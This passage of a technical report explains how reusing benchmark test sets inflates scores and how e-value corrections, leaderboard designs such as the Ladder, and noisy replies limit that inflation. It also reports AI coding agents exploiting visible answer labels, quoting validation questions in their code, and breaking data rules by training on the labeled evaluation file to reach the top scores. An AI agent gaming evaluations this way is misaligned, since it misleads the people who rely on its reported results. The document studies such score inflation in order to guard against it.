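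The factor can be smaller if the replies are noisy. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, take the highest probability that any possible set of items would give each transcript, and use the sum of these probabilities in place of the number of transcripts. When replies are exact, each probability is 1 and the sum equals the number of transcripts. If the operator reverses each yes/no reply with probability 1/4, the highest probability for either reply is 3/4, so the sum for one reply is 1.5 instead of 2. For a hundred such replies, the factor is at most 1.5^100, which is about 58 bits instead of 100. Esposito and colleagues prove their bound for error probabilities and p-values, and the same sum bounds the average of a selected e-value.

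Correcting the e-value restores the guarantee that its average, counting only the cases in which the claim is false, is at most 1. The proof of e-LOND requires this condition, which is also enough for averaging e-values.

### Prior weights on models

Dividing by M treats all possible models alike. An evaluator can instead assign each possible model a weight before anyone draws the items, with weights that add up to at most 1. The corrected e-value is then the selected model's e-value times its weight. As before, it is valid because the selected product cannot exceed the sum of all the products, which averages at most 1. Equal weights of 1/M give the transcript-counting rule.

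Suppose a developer puts half the weight on the model it plans to release and divides the other half equally among 1,000 named variants. The planned model then needs an e-value of 40 to pass at the 5% level, while each variant needs 40,000.

Weights have an advantage over counting transcripts because the bound holds however the developer chose the model. It holds even if the developer saw every score, or the items themselves, because the sum covers every model that has a weight. But it is hard to give a reasonable weight to a model that nobody had thought of when the benchmark began.

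Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, use the length of a model's description for this purpose. A description of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, and these weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. Describing a neural network by its millions of parameters would make the weight uselessly small, so they describe the training procedure instead. They imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up, and they count the bits this referee would need to reproduce the result. The referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because that technique was common before the test set existed. Batch normalization came later and might have become popular because it improved scores on this test set, so the instruction to use it needs a full explanation.

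They applied the method to two image-recognition models, using 50,000 ImageNet test images. ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.49%, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Its description took 729 bits, which gave an upper limit of 8.49% on the true error at 95% confidence. If the referee is assumed to know AlexNet, an earlier model that may have been designed without using this test set, the description shrinks to 426 bits and the limit to 7.39%. DenseNet-264 had a measured error of 5.29%, and its corresponding limits were 9.55% and 8.08%.

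These limits come from a standard concentration bound rather than from e-values, but they rest on the same weighting. They are useful because several hundred bits are few compared with 50,000 images. They also depend on how the bits are counted. Arora and Zhang count English text at one bit per character. At ten bits per word, the longer ResNet description grows from 729 to 1,032 bits and its limit rises to 9.49%. Someone also has to judge what an expert knew at the time, which is difficult for a person who has read the work published since.

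### P-values need the same factor

The counting argument also works for p-values. Suppose there are M possible final models, each with a valid p-value. For any one model, the chance that the claim is false and its p-value is at most a is no more than a. The chance that this happens for at least one of the M models is at most M × a. Multiplying the selected p-value by M therefore makes it valid again. With prior weights, the selected p-value is instead divided by that model's weight.

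Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) prove a more general version in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*. They measure how much the selected test reveals about the data by the largest factor by which learning which test was selected can raise the probability of any dataset. If that factor is at most 2^k, an evaluator who wants a 5% error level needs a p-value of at most 0.05/2^k, which again corresponds to an e-value threshold of 20 × 2^k.

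In the majority-vote example, 320 correct answers out of 500 give a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. Without correction, both this p-value and the e-value would pass easily. The correction multiplies the p-value by 2^100, which raises it far above 1, so it fails just as the e-value did. E-values therefore protect against adaptive overuse no better than p-values do.

E-values can even be slightly worse than p-values for a single test of fixed size. With the same 320 correct answers, the e-value of 78 million would still reach 20 after a correction for almost 22 bits of feedback, while the p-value would remain significant after a correction for almost 28 bits. The difference comes from the conservative threshold for e-values and from the bet, which was on 60% when the score was 64%. An evaluator may still prefer e-values for averaging dependent reports or continuing to test on new items, but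 the reuse is not a reason to prefer them.

### If developers are not adversaries

The factor of 2^b covers every possible way of using b bits of feedback, including ways that nobody would try. One could object that no serious developer submits random answers. Developers change their models for technical reasons, they want the models to work for customers, and most look at a benchmark score only to check that a change helped.

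This reply is well supported. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that its worst-case analysis assumes an analyst with no prior knowledge of the correct answers, whereas a real analyst usually starts with a model that does far better than guessing. Blum and Hardt add that developers who respond to a score only when it is well above their previous best ignore most of the small fluctuations that the attack exploits. Hardt and Recht, who call the attack "overfitting by ensembling", observe that popular benchmarks would quickly become useless if the worst case occurred in practice.

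Developers can carry out this attack without bad intentions, because trying many variants, keeping what scored well and combining the results are all part of their ordinary work. Nakkiran and Błasiok give a similar example in which a scientist tests many features one at a time, notes whether each correlates positively or negatively with the outcome, and combines them using those signs. The combined feature passes a test on the same data even though none of the features is really related to the outcome. They suggest that this could represent the mistake of an honest but careless scientist.

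Skipping the correction because developers are probably harmless also changes the kind of assurance that an e-value provides. An evaluator who reports an e-value of 20 is stating that a false claim would score this high at most 5% of the time, whatever the model and however the developer built it. This worst-case guarantee is the reason to report an e-value instead of a plain score. Without the correction, the 5% no longer follows from the mathematics. It depends on how developers use scores, which evaluators can learn only by testing the models on fresh items. Arora and Zhang raise this difficulty about an earlier explanation for mild overfitting, the hypothesis that developers draw mainly on recent papers and forget older ones. They find the hypothesis interesting but "ultimately untestable", and add that it gives no way to notice when overfitting does occur.

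## How often reuse has produced false results

The correction for b bits of feedback covers the worst a developer could do with them. The protection a benchmark needs in practice depends on how far ordinary reuse pushes scores above the true rates. Most studies of human developers and large test sets have found only a small effect. Results from recent experiments with AI agents that search for high scores are more mixed.

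### Inflated scores and changed rankings

Overusing a benchmark can raise every model's score by a similar amount. The ranking then stays correct, but a claim such as "succeeds more than 70% of the time" may be false. Overuse can also raise some scores more than others and put the wrong model first. Many studies emphasize the ranking, which can be correct even when the scores are too high.

Even slight score inflation matters for claims that a model exceeds a set level. The earlier test of whether a model exceeds 70% on 500 items, with a bet on 75%, passes at 375 correct answers. If the model's true rate is exactly 70%, the claim is false. The table gives an original calculation of what happens in that case when reuse has raised the model's expected score on these items.

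| Inflation of the expected score | Average e-value | Chance that the false claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | under 1% |
| 1 point | 3 | 3% |
| 2 points | 11 | 7% |
| 3 points | 35 | 17% |
| 5 points | 371 | 52% |

Because the threshold is conservative, the chance of a false pass stays below 5% for inflation of up to about 1.5 points. Above that, the stated error level no longer holds.

### Fresh items for old benchmarks

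The best-known reassuring study is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019). It followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Existing models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). The order of the models largely held, and old and new accuracy lay close to a straight line.

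Accuracy can fall on a new test set because developers tuned their models to the old one, or because the new items are slightly harder. Harder images are the likelier cause here, since improvements on the old images mostly carried over to the new ones. If overuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had seen the most scores on the old set.

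That is reassuring about overuse, but not about claims that a model exceeds a given accuracy. A model that scored 75% on the old ImageNet images would have scored about 62% on the new ones, whatever caused the drop. The correction for feedback would not have caught this drop, because it assumes that new items come from the same population as the old ones.

When a competition splits its secret data at random, the items behind the public leaderboard and the final ranking should be about equally hard, so a systematic fall in scores from one to the other points to overuse. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two sets of scores for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle contestants have a reason for restraint that companies may lack. The prize depends on the final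 ranking, so contestants gain nothing from lucky scores on the public leaderboard, whereas a company can advertise its public score.

Mania and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that reuse does less harm because models built for the same benchmark tend to give the same answers. When two models agree on most items, a lucky draw of items raises both scores, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model benefits from luck only on the items where they differ.

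As a rough estimate of this effect, suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 75%, and a developer reports the best score on 500 items. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best score overstates the true accuracy by about 4.9 points on average. If any two models differ on only 10% of the items, with one right and the other wrong, the overstatement is about 2.5 points. Similarity halves the overstatement here, but the remainder is still enough to push the error rate above 5%.

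### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly. They tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, two with image-like data and three with language tasks. For each design, they drew 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 models on each split with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. From each batch of 30, they picked one model by its validation score and one by its test score, then compared the two on the test data. They trained 36,000 models in total.

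Picking by test score gave a small but detectable advantage for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. The advantage ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, from 0.7 to 1.6 on MNIST-1D (a small synthetic benchmark) and from 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On those three benchmarks, 20 of the 24 average advantages were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The advantage was zero in 41% of the MNIST-1D runs and 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, almost always because both rules picked the same model.

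Run-to-run variation is a lenient standard, though, because it averages out over repeated runs, while selection on the test items always raises the score. On 500 items, a gap at the top of the MRPC range would use up the conservative threshold's entire margin.

The rankings were identical under both rules on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, only one pair of adjacent models swapped places. This stability depends on every developer tuning in the same way. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa-v3-small beat RoBERTa-base under either rule, by 86.2% to 86.0% when both used validation data and by 87.2% to 87.1% when both used test data. If only RoBERTa's developer had tuned on the test data, RoBERTa would have led by 87.1% to 86.2%. Such mixed comparisons are likely on a shared benchmark, because some developers study the scores closely and others submit once.

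The experiment also tests a mild form of reuse. Random search chooses all 30 settings without using any scores, so the simple correction for a fixed list of 30 models would be enough. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. They add that each estimate covers one search by one team, whereas inflation on a real benchmark builds up over many teams.

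*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson et al., 2020) simulated many teams testing one hypothesis after another on the same open dataset. It showed that this can increase the number of false positives even though each test looks sound by itself. These false positives come from failing to account for the total number of tests, so they would arise even if no researcher reacted to earlier results. The simulation relies on stated assumptions and does not measure how often real researchers make such errors.

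### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

The most prominent dispute about a language-model leaderboard concerns hidden tests of this sort. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

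Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation, but they report it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

In a live experiment, they also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Each comparison uses a single pair, and the uncertainty intervals overlap in both, but the first pair still shows that chance alone can move a model several places.

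*Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation takes the maximum of numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the result depends entirely on the curve's chosen width. The rebuttal's own simulation of up to 50 identical submissions found negligible differences, "an order of magnitude less than claimed".

The live experiment helps show how much of the gain is luck. The identical copies had uncertainty intervals of about ±20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 if these are 95% intervals. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 24. More votes would shrink both figures. These errors are far below 100 points, but they are about as large as the gap between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which was enough to place four models between them. Variants that differ would produce a larger gain, but part of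 it would be deserved because the provider would also be finding a better model.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. LMArena also promised to state openly that all providers may test several variants before release. Its current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow this and mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. A policy that Arena (2026) updated in April also requires the provider to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If the model is not public within two weeks of the score's release, Arena removes it from the leaderboard.

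Fresh votes correct a lucky score because they are new data about a model the provider has already chosen. A benchmark with a fixed held-out split gets no new data, so the lucky score stays on the leaderboard. Readers also cannot tell from fresh votes how many variants a provider tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently, but it still shares private results only with the provider, who can withdraw a model during testing.

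### AI agents that search for a high score

An AI agent can build, submit and revise hundreds of models in the time a human team needs for a few. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies date from when people did this work, so they cannot show how often reuse produces false results at that pace.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), which tested agents based on the language model Claude. The agents developed models on eight datasets, including image classification, census and language modeling datasets. They made up to several hundred attempts and received a validation score after each one, but never saw the validation examples. On all eight datasets, validation performance stayed close to performance on a separate holdout, which gave an unbiased measure, throughout the search.

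They explain this by how little information a successful strategy contains. A second agent received only the training data and a 32-token summary of the first agent's method. It came within 5% of the first agent's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A summary that short has little room for details of particular validation examples, so most of the performance must have come from generally useful choices. This is the idea behind Arora and Zhang's description-length weights, with an AI agent in place of the expert referee.

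The validation sets were large, however, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples on the five classification tasks. With 300 submissions, even the deliberate majority-vote attack would gain only about 2.5 points on 50,000 yes/no items, compared with 23 on 500. The lack of visible overfitting on large sets is therefore weak evidence that small sets would avoid it.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran longer searches, in which agents worked on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours each, using eight processors. A fixed hidden split scored every candidate solution. Average performance on the real test data rose from the 72nd percentile of the competition leaderboards after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Choosing the final solution by its score on this heavily reused split worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on a split not used in the search. When agents instead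 reported their own scores on changing splits, progress stalled after the first day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the "overfitting" in earlier studies, though they do not rule out true overfitting as agents get more computing power.

This result concerns which solution to pick. A reused score can still be useful for picking good solutions while overstating how well all of them perform, and the accuracy of a capability claim depends on the size of that overstatement.

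### Smaller test sets and richer feedback

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, measured this overstatement on a validation set about the size of many language-model benchmarks. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the software around a fixed video-understanding model, such as the code that selects which frames the model sees. In one run of 50 rounds, the score on 450 validation questions rose 8.5 points, from 66.2% to 74.7%. On 2,250 questions not used in the search, it rose 5.0 points, from 63.4% to 68.4%. The validation score therefore overstated the real improvement by 3.5 points.

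An evaluator with only the 450 questions could easily have accepted the doubtful claim that the true rate exceeds 69%. The score of 74.7% is 336 correct answers, which, with a bet on 75%, gives an e-value of about 33, well over the threshold of 20. The estimate from the larger sample is 68.4%, give or take 1.9 points, so the claim is more likely false than true. Overuse does not account for all of the difference, because the version the agent started from already scored 2.8 points higher on the validation questions than on the others.

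To isolate the effect of feedback, Lin and colleagues varied what the agent could see on another benchmark, LongVideoBench. One group of agents saw only which questions the system had answered correctly and counts such as the number of frames used. A second group also saw the text of the questions and a record of each attempt, and a third saw the video frames as well. The average gap between validation and held-out scores was 2.0 points for the first group and 3.2 for the third. Programs that people had written without seeing the validation data showed no gap.

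On the 500-item test, a model with a true rate of 70% would pass about 7% of the time if its score were inflated by 2.0 points, and about 20% of the time if it were inflated by 3.2 points. Both rates exceed the stated 5%. Even the first group received far more information than a single score, because each submission returned a right-or-wrong result for each of several hundred questions, or several hundred bits.

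Validation scores also became less reliable for ranking programs. Among programs from the first group, a one-point lead on the validation questions corresponded to an average lead of 0.54 points on new questions, compared with only 0.30 points for the third group. The agents that saw the question text also quoted validation questions in their code more often than chance would explain, mostly in comments about why they had made a change.

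An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of the speed of agents that operate computers, describes a more extreme case. A coding agent had to choose 32 of 107 tasks and find a formula that predicts a model's score on all 107 from those 32. It had results from six models, and after each attempt it saw its average prediction error on them. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00, which suggests that the search had overfitted the six models used for validation.

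The gaps are largest when agents can see the answers. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, validation results were more than 10% better than holdout results at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found coding agents exploiting visible answer labels in 403 of 1,326 runs. Both cases are closer to a leak than to overuse.

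### Gains that carry over to other tasks

Some automated searches have found improvements that hold well beyond the test that selected them. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code over eight days. The system kept a rewrite only if it beat the best earlier version on hidden scores. This happened seven times, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent matched or beat an agent that engineers had refined over two years on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting. The researchers work at Weco AI, which developed both agents. The outside results show that the search found a real improvement, but they don't show how much of the 0.075 rise would remain on new tasks of the original kind.

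A gain can also be real on new items from the same source and mostly disappear elsewhere. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, in 584 separate runs. They scored the finished programs on a million flights that no agent had seen, from the same year as the data the agents had tuned on. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain. An e-value computed from the same-year flights could have been valid, but it would have supported a claim about that year only.

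Picking the top score can also select for runs that break the rules. In their main comparison of 312 runs, ten broke the data rules, for example by training on the labeled evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

### Whether older evidence applies to automated search

In the reassuring studies, the test sets were mostly large, developers usually received one number per submission, and similar models competed with each other. Familiar tasks such as image classification also reward standard methods, which an agent can describe in a few words. Where these conditions held, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, automated search did little harm. In contrast, Lin and colleagues' agents had a few hundred questions and detailed feedback, and they wrote specialized code for a less familiar task. Their scores were inflated enough to push the error rate above 5%.

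Leaderboards that report many scores per model also depart from these conditions. Allouah and Duchi argue that good experience with single-score leaderboards need not carry over to them. Their deliberate attacks support this argument but do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

The number of queries is the largest uncertainty. Bertran and colleagues' agents made several hundred queries at most. Lin and colleagues examined more than 4,000 candidate programs, but these came from many separate runs. None of these studies reports an ordinary search in which one agent queried the same score thousands of times. In the majority-vote attack, making ten times as many submissions roughly triples the gain at first. If ordinary search did the same, an inflation of 1 point after 300 queries would become about 3 points after 3,000, and the chance of passing a false claim on the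 500-item test would rise from 3% to 17%.

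## Limiting what the benchmark reveals

Nobody can check how every developer used past scores, but the benchmark operator decides how much feedback developers receive. The operator therefore controls the size of the correction, which is a factor of 2^b for b bits of feedback.

Publishing e-values instead of scores does not by itself limit what the benchmark reveals. On the 500-item test with a bet on 75%, only a score of 375 correct answers gives an e-value of 21.8, so anyone who knows the bet can work out the score. An exact e-value therefore reveals the same nine bits as an exact score, and the operator has to withhold the number to reveal less.

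### Pass or fail only

An operator can tell claimants only whether each claim passed, which reveals one bit per claim. Dwork and colleagues analyze this kind of access in their SparseValidate method. It accepts any yes/no question about the held-out data, even one whose answer could flip when a single item changes, such as whether a model's e-value reaches the threshold.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, worked out how to test a long series of models under this rule. They had medical software in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration, where several of them worked, had taken an interest in letting manufacturers update machine learning products after approval, but a new test set for every update is expensive. In their setting, a developer proposes T modifications one after another, learns only whether each one passed, and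 may use that result to choose the next.

With pass/fail replies, there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, for a total of 2^T − 1. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level equally among them, so with 15 modifications an e-value must reach 20 × 32,767, or about 655,000. Counting transcripts for the fifteenth claim alone would give a threshold of about 328,000. The Bonferroni threshold is higher because it limits the chance of even one false pass among all 15 claims.

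An operator can shrink the tree by ruling out some histories. If the operator retires the split after the third pass, only 575 possible models remain, and the threshold falls to 11,500.

Feng and colleagues gain more by reallocating the error level within the tree as claims pass. The developer first divides it among the possible models, giving larger shares to the likelier ones. When a claim passes, its share moves to the claims that come after it, which is called alpha-recycling. In the most confident plan, the developer gives the whole 5% to the first claim, moves it to the next claim after each pass, and stops testing at the first failure. Every claim then needs an e-value of only 20. This is safe because testing continues only after a pass, which leaves one possible model at each step, and because the first false claim must pass a test at the full 5% level before any later false claim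 is tested.

Recycling works with e-values without modification, because one divided by an e-value is a valid p-value. A claim assigned a share w of the 5% error level needs an e-value of at least 20/w.

Two further procedures use the similarity between successive versions of a model. One uses it within each run of failures that follows a pass. The other requires the developer to write down an exact updating plan beforehand, such as refitting the model on each new batch of data. The test then gains more power the more closely the real models resemble the planned ones, whose results the operator never releases. Both procedures require knowing how the test statistics vary together, which e-values alone do not provide.

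Feng and colleagues tried the procedures in two simulations with a target error rate of 10%. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the first simulation, a developer tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases with 50 modifications, all worse than the starting model. Uncorrected testing approved at least one of them 75% of the time. By the end it certified an AUC gain of at least 0.02, when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures stayed within the 10% target. The uncorrected procedure also revealed only passes and fails, so limiting the feedback in this way was not enough to prevent the false approvals.

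The second simulation had a well-meaning developer, 800 test cases and 15 tests. Plain Bonferroni approved 2 modifications on average, and recycling alone approved 4.5. The two procedures that also use similarity approved 5 and 5.5. Most of the gain came from recycling, which is the part that carries over to e-values. On real intensive-care data, with 500 admissions in the test set, the procedures ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller.

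### New records only

Developers usually want a number, and a leaderboard exists mainly to show the best model so far. The Ladder of Blum and Hardt gives them a number only when that best score changes:

1. The leaderboard shows the best score so far.
2. The operator scores each new submission in private.
3. If the new score beats the displayed one by more than a fixed step, such as 2 points, the operator rounds it to the nearest step and displays it.
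4. Otherwise the display stays as it was, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

To carry out the majority-vote attack, an attacker must learn whether each random submission scored above or below 50%. Under the Ladder, one or two lucky submissions may set a record, and after that nearly all the others get the same reply.

Correcting an e-value involves counting the possible transcripts of what the leaderboard displays. In an example constructed for this report, a leaderboard starts at 60% and rises in steps of 2 points, which leaves 20 higher levels. The operator accepts 100 submissions and retires the split at the fifth record. Depending on when the records occur and which levels they reach, there are about 1.2 trillion possible transcripts, or 40 bits. With 1,000 submissions, the count rises to only 57 bits. Reporting exact scores for 100 submissions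 to a 500-item split would take about 897 bits.

Prior weights can lower the e-value required after histories with few records. Suppose the operator gives one sixth of the total weight to each possible number of records, from none to five. There are 2,000 possible histories with exactly one record in 100 submissions, so each gets a weight of 1/12,000, which is a correction of less than 14 bits. A model built after one of these histories needs an e-value of 240,000.

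The Ladder has to be right only about the best model, so it also avoids a limit on leaderboards that must answer every query accurately. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reports that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient method can keep all its answers even mildly accurate for more than about n² adaptive queries on n items.

This protection reduces accuracy. The Ladder's error bound shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many items. Hardt's randomized version improves the rate to 1/n^0.4, so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many. Halving the error for a model fixed in advance takes only four times as many.

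*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considered a participant with many accounts. Its bound on the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, because each account gets its own stream of records. The same reasoning applies to many companies that read each other's results. A single stream of records for the whole field reveals much less than a separate stream for each developer.

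### Records in many rankings at once

Language-model leaderboards usually list scores by task, and users weight the tasks differently, so a model that is mediocre overall can still set a record under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi study how much this matters when a developer submits a model, a user names a weighting of the criteria, and the operator reports only the best score so far under that weighting.

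For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for accurate answers grows like log k in the number of submissions k, as it does without adaptive reuse. With about log k criteria, it grows like the square root of k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions. Between these cases, the required test size grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies the square root of k by ten. These are worst-case results at a fixed accuracy and confidence.

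How much a leaderboard reveals by reporting only records depends on how many records can occur. With one ranking and a minimum step of 2 points, the best score can improve at most 50 times before it reaches 100%. With several criteria, many more models can become the best in turn, each by a clear margin under some weighting of the criteria. Allouah and Duchi call the length of the longest such sequence the frontier capacity, and it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A developer can then design each submission to win under a known weighting, whatever the items are, and to reveal a small piece of information about the items through its score. The developer therefore learns something new about the items every round, even though the leaderboard reports only records.

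Publishing only the winner's name, not a score, doesn't remove the problem when there are many criteria. A developer can submit two models that differ only by a known amount, see which one wins, and narrow down the hidden value by repeated halving.

Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, stores a new model's results only if they improve the best score under at least one allowed weighting by a clear margin, and it adds random noise to what it stores. An operator can also restrict the weightings. If users may rank models on only one criterion at a time, the maximum number of improvements grows in proportion to the number of criteria. With five criteria and a margin of 2 points, there can be at most 250 improvements.

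#### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two existing models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers" that each assign every prompt to one of the two at random. After submitting the routers, they combined the ones that looked good into a final router by majority vote. They used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three benchmarks, and repeated the attack 250 times with different random splits.

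They compared two kinds of feedback. Under scalar feedback, the leaderboard revealed a router's overall score only if that score was a new record. Under Pareto feedback, it revealed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

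| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Held-out items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 2,126 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 408 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 5,438 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 2,562 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. The published best score was also less accurate under Pareto feedback. The largest gap between scores on the reused and held-out items, at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 8.4 points, compared with 4.1 under scalar feedback.

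On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed results for 1,018 random routers on average, and scalar feedback for about two. Even so, scalar feedback had a false-winner rate of 56%. This version resembled the Ladder but had no minimum step, so a record among tens of thousands of submissions could be luck. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point, the rate fell to 8.4% under scalar feedback, compared with 66.8% under Pareto feedback. A larger step removes more false winners but also hides some real improvements.

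The correction an e-value would need differs just as much. Just recording which 1,018 of the roughly 32,800 routers got a reply takes about 6,500 bits, while recording which two did takes 29. On 1,064 right-or-wrong items, an e-value against a success rate of 50% cannot exceed 2^1,064, so no claim could survive the 6,500-bit correction.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh samples. Developers respond mostly to clear improvements, which protects a leaderboard with a single ranking much better than one with ten rankings.

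### Noisy answers

An operator can also add noise to the replies. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, known as Thresholdout, combines noise with a rule that withholds the holdout score when it is close to the training score. It assumes that the developer has training data from the same source as the hidden items. For a language-model benchmark, the nearest equivalent to that data would be a public practice set.

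The procedure compares each model's scores on the open and hidden data. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, such as one point, the developer gets only the open score, which confirms that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added, and a budget shrinks by one. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering. The number of questions it can answer is exponential in n, provided that only a limited number reveal overfitting.

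The constants in the proof are large, however. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, accuracy to within 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas of Dwork and colleagues require about 7 million hidden items. The procedure may work with far fewer in practice, but the proof does not cover that case.

#### Max-information and the e-value correction

Adding noise to the replies protects the items through differential privacy, which limits how much the replies can depend on any one item. Replacing a single item changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. Dwork and colleagues connect this limit to testing through max-information, the measure Rogers and colleagues use in their p-value correction. If the max-information is k bits, seeing the replies raises the probability of any particular set of items by a factor of at most 2^k. Bits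 from successive replies add up, and nothing a developer does with the replies afterwards can increase the total.

The e-value correction takes one line to derive. Write P(s, m) for the probability that the items are s and the developer ends up with model m, and write E_m(s) for that model's e-value on those items. Counting only models for which the claim is false,

Σ P(s, m) · E_m(s) ≤ 2^k · Σ P(s) · P(m) · E_m(s) ≤ 2^k.

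The first inequality follows from the definition of max-information because E_m(s) is nonnegative. The second holds because each model's e-value averages at most 1 over items drawn independently of that model. Dividing the reported e-value by 2^k therefore restores an average of at most 1.

Most useful bounds are approximate, meaning they allow an additional failure probability β. For p-values, Rogers and colleagues show that the threshold α then becomes (α − β)/2^k. By Markov's inequality, the matching e-value threshold is 2^k/(α − β). However, an e-value divided by 2^k is no longer a true e-value, because in the rare failures it could be enormous and push up the average. To bring the average back to at most 1, the evaluator can divide the e-value by 2^k, cap the result at 100 and divide again by 1 + 100β, which is 1.1 when β = 0.1%. Anyone who plans to average the e-value with others needs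 the cap and the second division.

Whether noise is worth adding depends on the size of the benchmark. These figures are an original calculation using the bound of Dwork and colleagues, for one score with noise of about 1 point and β = 1%. On 50,000 items, the bound is 1.2 bits, and a later claim needs an e-value of 57, compared with one million after an exact score. On 500 items, the same noise gives a bound of 25 bits, which is worse than the nine bits from counting the possible exact scores. One item changes the score much more in a small benchmark, so noise of 1 point hides its effect poorly.

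An operator who gives many noisy replies needs a looser form of privacy, which allows the e^ε limit to fail with a tiny probability. The privacy loss then grows with the square root of the number of analyses instead of in proportion to it. Rogers and colleagues prove a max-information bound for this form. For the same correction factor, the operator can then permit roughly the square of the previous number of tests.

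The bound holds if the loosely private replies come before the short exact ones. In the reverse order, a short exact summary of the items and a loosely private reply can together reveal the entire dataset. An operator who mixes pass/fail results with noisy scores should therefore use the strict form of privacy, which combines safely with short exact replies in any order.

#### Why a limit on average information is weaker

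Mutual information, a more familiar measure than max-information, averages the number of bits revealed over all outcomes, whereas max-information takes the worst outcome. Mutual information can therefore be low even when a rare outcome reveals very many bits.

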